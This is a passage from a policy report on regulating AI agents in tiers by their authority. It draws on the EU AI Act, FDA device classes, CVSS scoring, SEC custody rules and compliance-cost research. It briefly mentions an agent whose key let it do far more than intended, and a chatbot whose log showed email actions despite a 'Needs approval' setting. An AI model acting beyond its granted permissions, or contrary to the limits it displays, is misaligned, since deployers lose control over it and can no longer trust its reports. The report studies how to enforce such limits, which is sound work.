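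Tiers based on training compute or developer size are the easiest to administer, mainly because they involve so few companies and each already knows its own compute and size. Tiers based on use or authority are harder to administer, and regulators have much more experience with use than with authority.

### Sorting systems under the EU's AI Act

In March 2023, before the AI Act was final, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in ordinary company departments. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class. Of the remaining 40%, one system might be banned, and appliedAI could not classify the others. Accounting and finance had the highest share of unclear systems, at 7 of 10. Much of the uncertainty came from single terms in the draft, such as "safety component", which product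 laws define differently.

A later study used the final law and had fewer unclear cases. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covers 628 German AI startups, of which the institute could not classify 69 (11%). One of these sells software that predicts battery performance. The software could be high-risk if it serves a safety function in a power grid. Of the other 559 startups, 25.4% had at least one high-risk product. The European Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the institute classed each startup by its riskiest product and left out the act's exemptions.

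Five language models voted on each product, and two people then reviewed the result. The vote matched the final label for 501 of the 559 startups. That match rate probably overstates how often independent assessors would agree, since the reviewers saw the models' answer before they gave their own. Of the 58 mismatches, 49 were low-risk startups that the models had classified as high-risk.

People inside companies have trouble too. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 67 employees of a large industrial company classify their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question of whether another EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. In an earlier round with 11 employees, those whose systems had many functions often struggled to classify them with confidence,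 which suggests that general-purpose agents would also be hard to classify. Schnitzer and colleagues recorded whether employees found the task hard, but not whether they classified their systems correctly.

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by luck:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

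Kappa measures how much assessors agree beyond what guessing would produce. If two assessors agree on 80 of 100 agents, and guessing would have produced agreement on 40, kappa is 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters reached 0.69 when they sorted the AI Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three kinds. They agreed most on duties to keep documents and least on requirements that called for judgement about AI-specific risks. Sorting sentences of a law is easier than sorting products whose details are partly unknown, so officials may agree less when they sort whole systems. Nobody seems to have published a kappa for agents sorted by authority.

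### Self-exemption and the draft guidelines

The provider of a system decides for itself whether the system is high-risk, and national authorities can check the decision later. A provider can also exempt a system whose use is on the high-risk list. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) sets out the four grounds, any one of which is enough:

- The system does a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
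- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, and doesn't replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

A tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's inputs can qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants or profiles people can't. According to Hogan Lovells, the provider must carry out and document its assessment before the system goes on the market. It must also register the exempted system in an EU database, so authorities can find it. Even so, the provider makes the first decision on whether the duties apply to it, and authorities will probably examine only a small share of the assessments.

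The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, include worked examples meant to reduce disagreement. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

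Under the draft, a provider that presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as having intended those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. In the earlier example, a furniture shop used a general office agent to rank job applicants. If the agent's seller had advertised it for every office task, the seller could already have been the provider of a high-risk system before the shop did anything.

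Under the draft, agents that work together also count as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision on the high-risk list. Only parts that are truly separable and do procedural or preparatory work can stay outside that system. The specimen rule treats linked agents in a similar way, and it too leaves unclear where a system ends. The appliedAI Institute describes a recruitment platform with a CV screener, a video-interview analyser, a note-writing assistant and a dashboard of candidates' feedback. Considered separately, the first two are high-risk, the third only requires disclosure that it is AI, and the fourth is low-risk. The employer built one part and several suppliers built the others, so no single supplier can see the whole system.

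Freshfields explains that human involvement doesn't change a system's class by itself, though it can support a claim that the system's role is only preparatory. This makes the classification easier to administer than a rule that puts an agent in a lower class when a person approves its requests, because officials can classify the agent without judging how carefully somebody checks those requests.

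Software companies dislike duties that depend on how others use or change their products. BSA, their trade association, argues that draft guidelines on the act split responsibility between whoever changed a system and an upstream provider that cannot see the change. This objection is fair when a customer secretly repurposes a narrow product, but it has less force when the provider advertised that use.

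Once they have classified a system, companies also have to know what the duties require. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In late June, the EU's governments gave final approval to amendments that delayed them, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026). A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. A legislature that wants outside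 tests for Tier 3 agents should expect to wait years for an agreed test.

### Three classes of medical device

Schnitzer and colleagues find the EU's medical-device classes less open to interpretation than the AI Act's, and suggest that decades of regulatory practice may explain this. The American system leaves even less to interpretation, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does most of the classifying. It has divided about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, and a manufacturer looks up its type in a public database to find its class and duties.

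| Class | Example | Main requirement before sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Tongue depressor | General rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing; most types need no FDA review |
| II | Powered wheelchair | Usually, evidence that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, plus rules specific to the type |
| III | Implanted pacemaker | FDA approval based on scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective |

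A device unlike any on the market starts in Class III, whatever its risk, but the manufacturer can ask the FDA to create a new device type in a lower class. This default encourages companies to share evidence that they would have reason to withhold if unknown products started in the lowest class. A manufacturer unsure of its device's class can also ask the FDA in writing.

The FDA classifies software, like hardware, by what it does. A program that examines brain scans and alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke is in Class II. Some software for doctors doesn't count as a device, provided that it doesn't analyse images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. That last condition is a stricter test of human oversight than requiring someone to click "approve", because the doctor must be able to reach their own conclusion.

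The EU sorts medical devices into four classes and classifies software mainly by its consequences. Under the 2017 regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. This is a working legal rule that depends on reversibility. The class is based on the worst plausible effect of a decision, so it doesn't vary with the quality of the hospital that uses the software. If the manufacturer and the outside body that inspects the device disagree about its class, a national authority decides.

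Software changes more often than pacemakers do, and US law has allowed for this since 2022. A medical device manufacturer can submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and the tests it will run on each. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes within it need no new application. A similar plan for an AI agent could state the most the agent will ever be allowed to do, and leave the deployer free to change its permissions within that limit.

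### How consistently experts score security flaws

Scoring a risk takes much more judgement than looking up a listed type, but the computer security industry has done it on a huge scale. Under its Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions about each software flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Companies use the score's band, from low to critical, to decide which flaws to repair first.

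*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws, and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently, even for very common kinds of flaw. When 59 of them later scored the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings from before, despite having experience with the system and a written guide. People would probably be no more consistent with a twelve-dimension rubric such as the ARC framework for agents.

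CVSS assessors once had to judge whether a flaw in one component could affect others beyond that component's control, a question close to the problem of effective authority. Many users found it confusing, and version 4 of the standard, released in 2023, dropped it. Assessors now rate the damage to the flawed system and the damage to other systems separately. A form for agents could be split the same way, with one question about what the agent's credentials permit and another about which other programs act on its output.

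### Advisers with discretion or custody

US investment advisers already have duties that grow with the authority clients give them, regardless of how sophisticated the advisers' methods are. An adviser who only makes recommendations has the basic duties, which include acting in the client's interest and disclosing conflicts. More duties apply if the adviser has discretion, meaning the power to choose trades without asking the client. The strictest duties apply to advisers with custody, which means holding a client's money or securities or having any authority to obtain them.

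| Adviser's authority | Main added duties |
| --- | --- |
| Discretion over trades | Describe the discretion and any limits on it to clients; disclose financial trouble that could affect the service; in many states, keep a net worth of at least $10,000 |
| Custody | Keep the assets with a bank, broker or other qualified custodian; have good reason to believe that it sends clients statements at least quarterly; normally undergo a surprise examination by an independent accountant every year; in many states, keep a net worth of at least $35,000 |
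| Custody, when the adviser or an affiliate is also the custodian | All of the custody duties, plus a yearly outside report on internal controls and stricter requirements for the accountant |

The net-worth figures come from a model rule for state-supervised advisers, which are mostly small firms. An adviser that falls short of the required net worth can generally post a bond instead. The rule applies, on a small scale, the idea that financial backing should grow with authority.

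The definition of custody includes authority that an adviser has never used. An adviser who knows a client's online password has custody if the login allows withdrawals to other people. An adviser who serves as trustee of a client's trust also has custody, with a few exceptions such as a family trust. Power to trade alone doesn't count as custody. It lets an adviser lose a client's money on a bad trade but not take it, because in a normal trade cash leaves the client's account only when securities of the same value arrive.

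That boundary is disputed. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to treat discretion over trades as custody, and it withdrew the plan in 2025. But custody as a category has lasted for decades, and the SEC has mostly adjusted the duties attached to it. The SEC tightened the duties in 2009 after the fraud of Bernard Madoff, whose firm held its clients' assets itself and sent them false statements, which is why the duties are heaviest when nobody independent holds the assets.

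Some kinds of custody bring lighter duties. An adviser that can withdraw only its own fees has custody but needs no surprise examination. In 2017 the SEC's staff accepted a similar exception for standing instructions to pay a particular third party. The client must name the payee in writing, the custodian must verify the instruction and notify the client of each transfer, and the adviser must be unable to change the payee's details. An agent that can pay only suppliers whose bank details a person has entered is in nearly the same position and could reasonably have lighter duties than one that can add payees.

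Advisers can also acquire custody without meaning to. A client normally signs one contract with the adviser and another with the custodian, often a standard form that the adviser has never seen. In 2017 the SEC's staff warned that some of these forms let the adviser withdraw money for any purpose. The adviser then has custody even if its own contract with the client forbids withdrawals, because the custodian isn't bound by that contract and would still carry out the adviser's instruction.

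As a remedy, the staff suggested a letter to the custodian, signed by both the client and the custodian, that limits the adviser's authority to ordinary trading. In 2018 the staff added that it wouldn't pursue an adviser that had no copy of the form and no reason to know its contents, unless the adviser had recommended or required that custodian.

Advisers also often fail to notice custody that arises in other ways. In 2013 the SEC's examiners reported that about a third of recent examinations with significant deficiencies involved custody problems. Some advisers hadn't realised that having a client's account password or serving as a trustee gave them custody. These were professional firms, most with a compliance officer, so a bakery that connects an AI agent to its bank account is even less likely to read the terms.

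### Agents with inadvertent authority

The PocketOS agent had inadvertent authority because its key let it do far more than intended. Under the specimen rule, limits that exist only in a prompt already do not count. If the rule followed the SEC's approach, limits in the deployer's contract with the vendor would not count either, unless the bank or cloud company had accepted them and would refuse a request that broke them.

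The 2018 exception also carries over reasonably well. A small deployer that uses a vendor's standard connection to its bank, and has no reason to suspect that the connection allows more than the vendor says, shouldn't be penalised for the error. The vendor should be held responsible because it chose the connection.

Custody also suggests how to deal with permissions that change constantly. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes systems that grant access for one task and remove it when the task ends. An agent in such a system may have no permissions at one moment and control of the payroll five minutes later. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change, which could mean several assessments a day. The tier could instead depend on the most access the agent could obtain without a person's agreement, much as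 custody depends on authority to obtain assets. It would then change only when somebody raised that limit.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the number of firms. The SEC supervises roughly 16,000 advisers and in recent years has examined about one in eight of them annually, or around 2,000. If half a million firms in a country ran agents, a regulator examining 2,000 a year would take 250 years to reach them all. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for matters such as permission constraints and control over deployment.

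Many deployers also can't say what their agents are allowed to do. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that most organisations don't know what their AI systems can access, and cite an estimate that machine identities, meaning accounts or keys that belong to software, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. Most of these aren't agents, but an inspector looking for the agents in a firm of 1,000 people might have to search 80,000 entries. The information exists in access-control systems, but it is spread across many suppliers, mostly in incompatible formats.

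Reversibility is harder still to assess, because it depends on backups and other things that access-control systems don't record. The law could set a default for each kind of action, as the EU does for medical software, so that assessors don't have to judge reversibility case by case. For example, it could treat deletions as irreversible unless the deployer shows that it recently restored the data from a copy the agent can't reach. Inspectors are much more likely to agree on whether a restoration test took place last month than on how reversible a deletion is.

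### Standard categories and machine-readable records

Assessors would agree more often if suppliers described permissions in the same terms. Google already sorts the permissions that outside apps can request for its users' accounts into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted. A developer who requests a restricted permission, such as reading all of a user's email, has to justify it to Google. If the app also handles the data on the developer's own servers, it generally needs an independent security assessment, which the developer must renew. These duties grow with the permission requested and don't depend on the developer's size or how capable the software is.

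Google's scheme also shows that a list of categories depends on a judgement about which harms matter. Google puts permission only to send email from a user's account in its middle group, below permission to read the user's email, because it is mainly protecting privacy. The specimen rule puts both in Tier 2, but a legislature worried about fraud might put sending higher. The legislature should make that choice once and openly, so that thousands of assessors don't each have to.

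Labels written by tool suppliers should be used with care. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Under the standard, software should not rely on these labels unless they come from a trusted supplier. The labels also don't quite measure reversibility. A tool that sends email deletes nothing, so its supplier could honestly mark it as non-destructive, even though nobody can take the message back.

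Some existing records contain the information a regulator would need to assign a tier. In the UK, a customer can authorise an outside company to make variable recurring payments from a bank account. The authorisation is a data file that names the payee and limits both the size of each payment and the total taken in a given period. The bank enforces all three restrictions. A program could read the file, compare it with the legal limits for each tier and report the tier in a fraction of a second, and any inspector who ran the program would get the same answer.

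Other machine-readable records are less useful for tiering. Under a protocol that Google released in 2025, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists what it can do and how other agents should prove their identity to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe how agents use the cards to decide whether to hand over a task. A card describes what the agent's owner offers but doesn't prove what the agent's credentials allow. The record used for tiering should come from the software that enforces the limit and be digitally signed so that the deployer can't edit it.

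Permissions are easy to record precisely for payments. For an agent that operates a whole computer, nobody can write a more precise record than a list of the accounts the computer is logged in to. Before adopting any categories, a regulator could have several assessors classify the same 50 permission records, measure their agreement using kappa, and rewrite or drop the categories on which they disagreed.

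### Registers and certified platforms

Senator Warner and the Center for AI Policy have each proposed a public register of agents, and *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) considers what a registration framework could look like. A register that listed every agent and its permissions would be out of date within days, and criminals could use it to find agents that control money. It would be more practical to register each Tier 3 deployer once, with its highest limits and an emergency contact, and keep the limits confidential. The EU does something similar with drones, where most operators register themselves and put one number on all their aircraft.

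A register records who is responsible but doesn't check anything. Most of the checking would have to happen on the platforms where companies build and run agents, because there are far fewer of them than deployers. An outside body could certify a platform after testing four things:

1. Software outside the model enforces every limit shown on the settings page. The chatbot that displayed "Needs approval" for email drafts while its log indicated otherwise would have failed this test.
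2. The log contains every action, and the agent can't alter it.
3. The platform calculates each agent's tier from its ceiling and from the agents it can exchange information with.
4. The platform blocks a change that would raise the tier until the deployer confirms that it has met the extra duties.

The accounting firm would then see its agent's tier on a screen instead of having to interpret a statute. If the bookkeeper tried to lift the £500 limit on unapproved payments, the platform would display a warning that the change would move the agent into Tier 3. The regulator would closely inspect perhaps a few dozen platforms, and would check a small random sample of deployers to find out whether the platforms had assigned the right tiers.

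Certification also has weaknesses. A certificate applies only to the version tested, and platforms change every week. The platform earns money from deployers, who would prefer lower tiers, so the regulator should compare the platform's records with those of banks and email providers. A platform also can't see a script that a customer runs elsewhere to act on the agent's output.

People can also run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own computers, with no platform provider to certify. The bank would still see each payment request, but it could tell that an agent sent it only if the agent used its own credential instead of its owner's password. A law could require deployers to give agents separate credentials, and require banks to offer them. Without separate credentials, a bank can't set a lower limit for an agent than for its owner.

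## What the tiers cost small firms

A bank can issue a separate credential for an agent at almost no cost to the customer. But a yearly outside test takes a far larger share of a bakery's revenue than of a supermarket chain's, because the tester runs much the same attacks and writes much the same report for both, and so charges them similar amounts.

### Fixed costs and firm size

The burden of a duty can be written as:

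**cost as a share of revenue = fixed cost ÷ revenue + variable cost per unit of revenue**

Reading the rules, writing a risk assessment and training a responsible person are mostly fixed costs, so they shrink relative to a firm's size as it grows. Approving payments is mostly a variable cost, because a firm that makes twice as many payments has twice as many to approve.

Suppose the Tier 3 duties cost any firm $60,000 a year, far more than the £4,000 assumed earlier for the accounting firm. That is 6% of revenue for a firm with $1 million in sales and 0.006% for a firm with $1 billion. Many small firms have profit margins below 6%.

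Suppose a firm can drop to Tier 2, where the duties cost $6,000, if a person approves its larger payments. The small firm makes 60 of these payments a month. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, checking them costs $2,400 a year. The large firm makes a thousand times as many, so at the same rate its checks would cost $2.4 million a year.

| | Firm with $1 million in revenue | Firm with $1 billion in revenue |
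| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the agent's authority and meet the Tier 3 duties | $60,000 (6%) | $60,000 (0.006%) |
| Cut the agent's authority and meet the Tier 2 duties | $8,400 (0.84%) | $2,406,000 (0.24%) |

The small firm will cut its agent's permissions, and the large one will pay for the test and keep them. On these figures, the break-even point is $22.5 million in revenue. Unsupervised agents therefore end up mostly at larger companies, even though the rule isn't based on firm size. The difference between small and large firms would be narrower if the large firm had to test each of its agents separately.

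The small firm is much better off than it would be under a rule that didn't let it move to a lower tier. It pays $8,400 instead of $60,000, and its agent can do less damage. But its staff now do work that a larger competitor has automated.

### When lighter duties for small firms make sense

Governments often respond to fixed costs by giving small firms lighter duties. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) presents an early economic model of this practice. In the model, the government taxes a harmful activity, and both the firm and the agency incur costs when the tax is collected. Firms differ in size because some have better managers. If compliance is cheaper per unit for large firms, lighter rules for small ones can sometimes make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

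A simplified test for a single duty captures much of the reasoning:

**impose the duty if harm prevented > firm's compliance cost + regulator's cost**

If harm grows with firm size but the cost of the duties doesn't, duties on small firms will often fail this test. In the earlier invented example, the accounting firm's agent lost an expected £2,400 a month, or £28,800 a year. Duties costing $60,000 would cost more than they saved even if they prevented all of that loss. They could pass only if they also prevented a rare disaster, such as the theft of all £400,000 that the agent can reach. A payment cap would give most of the same protection at almost no cost.

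The argument for exemptions is weaker when small firms cause as much harm as large ones, or more. Kaplow (2017) notes in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful work to them. China, for instance, decided in 2015 to close small businesses that produced far more than their share of water pollution. Similarly, a large company that uses AI agents to make payments could outsource that work to a contractor small enough to be exempt.

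Kaplow also points out that Brock and Evans assume the government can see each firm's type. In Kaplow's model, the government sees only each firm's output, and firms above an output threshold must use a cleaner but costlier method. A firm that shrinks to escape the rule causes more harm per unit but makes fewer units. Suppose each unit causes $2 of harm under the rule and $3 without it. A regulated firm that makes 100 units causes $200 of harm. If it escapes the rule by cutting output to 60 units, harm falls to $180, but if it cuts output only to 90, harm rises to $270. In this example, harm falls only if the firm cuts output by more than a third.

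Higher compliance costs don't automatically justify a larger exemption, because the cost of a duty acts partly as a tax on the harmful activity, and some of the activity it discourages may not have been worth having. For example, if Tier 3 is expensive, a firm that would gain only a little from letting its agent pay without approval won't do so, which is usually a good outcome.

Exemptions can also discourage growth, as the bunching of French firms below 50 employees suggests. In *Regulation and small business*, Douglas and Pejoska surveyed the research and found that uniform rules burden small businesses more relative to their size, but that lighter treatment gives them a reason to stay small. Douglas and Pejoska prefer making compliance easier, since this lowers costs and leads more firms to comply.

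### What US employers spend

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures how much of their wage bill firms spend on following government rules. It grades 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applies the grades to a government survey of wages and occupations at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition and 3.33% by the broadest, which includes tax work.

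The share that firms spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Firms with around 500 employees spent a share about 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to laws that exempt small firms, and the fall to large firms being able to afford full-time specialists. They found no sign that differences in enforcement explained the pattern.

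Small firms' share is low largely because existing laws spare them, so it doesn't show that they could easily bear new duties. An authority rule with no allowance for size would not spare them. The measure also leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and any payments to outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys of finance and manufacturing, outside advice made up only 3% to 9% of compliance costs, but the share is probably higher at a firm with five staff and no compliance officer.

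The finding about mid-sized firms carries over best to AI agents. A firm with 300 employees may be too big for special treatment and too small to have a specialist team, and it may run dozens of agents.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applied to small app developers as well as large ones. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps in late 2017 and almost a million fewer by the end of 2018, a drop of about a third. New apps arrived at roughly half the earlier rate.

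Janßen and colleagues expected the apps that left to be mostly ones few people used, since their owners could already see they weren't worth the expense. The missing new apps matter more because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run, before counting any benefit to privacy.

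In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% extra costs and 36% not knowing the details of the law. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had quit altogether.

The figure for departures is probably too high. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store during the same period, and the number of apps on Apple's store fell much less, even though its developers faced the same law. The drop in new apps is better evidence because it appeared on both stores. Still, nobody can say how many apps would have arrived without the law, because it covers any app with users in the EU, which leaves few unaffected apps for comparison.

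Other research on the GDPR finds smaller average effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews estimates that the regulation cut technology firms' profits by 2.1%, and that it reduced the amount of data that firms stored by 26% but raised their production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, the robust finding is that the effect was uneven, because small firms bore the cost and the market became more concentrated to the benefit of large ones. The review approves of India's data protection law, which reserves the heaviest duties for the largest users of data.

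App developers are a reasonable comparison for startups that sell agents, since both can launch a product with a few people and very little money. They are a poorer comparison for a bakery that uses an agent. The GDPR also reduced revenue from targeted advertising, which a rule on agents' authority would not do, so such a rule, if similarly complex, would probably drive away fewer products.

### Medical devices that moved to a lower class

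The effects of heavy approval duties on small firms are easier to see in research on medical devices, because the FDA has moved some device types to a lower class and left similar ones where they were. Rogers (2025) compared the two groups before and after each move in *Regulating the Innovators*. The study covers 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses, and a larger group that moved from Class II to Class I.

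The savings can be large. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of Class III approval at $75 million and of Class II clearance at $24 million. After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. The number of first-time firms rose sevenfold, though from a base of only one per device type every ten years. Submissions from the firms with the least FDA experience rose by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. The smallest firms also had the largest increases in patents.

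The effects on safety depended on which classes were involved. Moving from Class III to Class II had no consistent effect on serious injuries, although Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which addressed an earlier version of the study, Fiedler described these results as mixed and somewhat noisy. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%.

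Rogers attributes that fall to legal liability. In the 1990s, the maker of a Class II device could often defend itself in court by citing the FDA's clearance. When its device moved to Class I, the maker lost that defence and had more reason to make the device safe. Makers whose devices moved to Class I in 2015 had no such defence to lose, and safety didn't improve.

Small firms improved safety less than large ones, probably because they can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. The share of injury claims that ended in a small firm's bankruptcy rose sharply after the moves to Class I. Lawsuits therefore do the least to deter carelessness in the firms that gain the most from lighter duties.

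The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to II tends to improve safety only for device types more than about 30 years old, and a move from II to I only after about 63 years. These rough estimates come from straight lines fitted to scattered points, but they suggest that lighter approval is safest once people know how a product fails. Agents that control bank accounts have been in use for a few years at most, so the results support cheap duties for small firms more than they support removing them.

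Requiring outside certification can create queues, as the EU found with medical devices. Its stricter regulation took full effect in May 2021 and required new certificates for many devices already on sale. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications, and the outside bodies that issue the certificates had granted 1,990. The trade association MedTech Europe reported that year that at least 15% of small and medium-sized manufacturers had no body willing to take them on. That figure comes from an industry that wanted relief, but the EU evidently accepted there was a problem, because in 2023 it extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028. If half a million firms needed a yearly test of their agents, testers would probably serve the largest customers first.

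### The bill for the EU's high-risk AI duties

All the main cost estimates for the EU's AI Act date from before it became law. In 2021 the European Commission calculated that the high-risk duties would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. Together these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's price. A business that used such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

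The Commission had ordered the study behind those figures from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study also estimated that a company with no quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correction, would need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to create one and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, used the upper figures to warn that a business with €10 million in turnover could have to pay €400,000. CEPS researchers replied that critics were applying the upper limits far too widely, because those limits were meant for companies starting from nothing.

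Both sides have a point, because the cost depends on which procedures a firm already has. A medical software company already has most of the required ones, while a three-person startup that ranks job applicants may have none. The typical cost is a poor guide to what the startup would pay, and the duties are most likely to drive out firms like it. Nobody has measured the actual cost because the duties haven't begun.

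The 2024 act already allowed small and medium-sized firms simpler technical documentation, lower fees for outside assessments, and lower maximum fines. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended several such measures to "small mid-caps", according to the CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. These firms have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that its opening article now lists small mid-caps alongside smaller firms as a focus of support for innovation. The changes should help the middle group that bore the highest costs in the American data.

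Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly bought time. For many firms, the delay may be the most valuable part. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, puts it at 16 months for listed uses. A company that would have spent €71,400 a year on a quality management system saves about €95,000 over that period, but the duties still apply when it ends.

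*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that total covers a whole package of changes to rules on data, cookies and AI, so it doesn't settle what the tiers cost small firms.

There aren't even disputed forecasts of this kind for authority tiers. No authority-based regime for agents has yet produced cost data, and China's Opinions leave the binding duties for later. A government that adopted such tiers could collect this data cheaply by asking a sample of deployers to record their compliance hours and fees in the first year.

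### Exempt small firms or cover them?

Supporters of size exemptions can argue that they are fair and can cite the cost-benefit model in Bradford's *Does Size Matter*, which supports exempting small businesses. A size test is also easy to apply, and California's revenue threshold exempts nearly every startup from the state's heaviest duties on frontier developers.

Nearly all deployers are small. About 99% of private businesses in the UK have fewer than 50 employees. A law that exempted them would cover a large manufacturer's agent that can only reorder paper towels, but not a small accounting firm's agent that can spend its clients' money.

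Exempting small firms is easier to defend for model developers than for deployers, because training a very powerful model usually takes a great deal of money, while giving an agent control of a bank account takes a few minutes. A firm's size therefore roughly indicates how much danger it can create as a developer, but is a very poor guide to what it can do as a deployer.

Authority tiers cover the accounting firm, but their critics can reply that the cost may lead small firms to choose weaker agents, as the firm with $1 million in revenue does in the illustration above. Small firms may also move to a large platform that handles compliance for them. If certifying a platform costs £200,000 a year, a company with a million business customers pays 20p per customer, while a startup with 50 customers pays £4,000 per customer. Tiers designed to protect clients of small firms could then leave a few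 suppliers in control of the market, much as the GDPR seems to have favoured large companies.

The objection about weaker agents is minor when the lost authority was worth little. A firm that can approve 60 payments for $2,400 a year loses at most that much by having to approve them. The objection is more serious for a startup whose whole product is an agent that acts without supervision. The objection about large platforms is stronger, because small suppliers that have left a market may not return even if small firms are later given relief.

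A legislature can apply the same tier and limits to all agents with the same authority, but vary how firms prove that they comply. A small firm would still need a cap on its agent's payments, for example, but could rely on the bank's record of the cap instead of commissioning its own test.

### Spreading the cost

Letting platforms meet most of the duties would cut deployers' costs the most. The platform would keep the logs, enforce the limits and pay for the outside test, and a deployer such as a bakery would only need to name somebody who can stop the agent. But relying on a shared service creates a new risk. *Who Pays When Shared Infrastructure Fails?* (2026) describes Indian textile and tannery firms, many of which depend on shared plants to treat their wastewater. When officials tightened enforcement, the firms that relied on shared plants were the most vulnerable, while those with their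 own treatment equipment, generally the larger exporters, kept operating.

If a regulator suspended an agent platform's certificate, thousands of small businesses could lose their agents on the same day. The law could reduce the damage by moving those agents to Tier 1 permissions instead of switching them off, unless the platform was actively unsafe. It could also require platforms to export logs and permission settings in a common format, so customers could move to a competitor.

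Standard bundles of permissions would help small suppliers as well as their customers. A regulator could publish a "supplier payments" bundle that lets an agent pay only people whose details staff have entered, up to £500 at a time and £5,000 a day. The design would be tested once. If the test cost £40,000 and 4,000 firms used the bundle, each firm's share would be £10. A startup could build its product around the bundle and need to show only that its software enforces the limits.

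Bundles fit ordinary firms best, so a firm with unusual needs would still pay for its own assessment or do without. A flaw in a popular bundle would also affect everyone who used it. The regulator should therefore keep the bundles narrow and be able to correct them quickly.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. It is unrelated to the sandboxes in which developers test agents. The UK's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining than similar firms that hadn't yet joined. Some of this difference may reflect the regulator's skill at choosing promising firms. A sandbox suits a startup with a new payment agent, because the startup can gather evidence of safety while the agent handles small sums. But officials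 have to supervise each participant, so sandboxes can't help hundreds of thousands of deployers.

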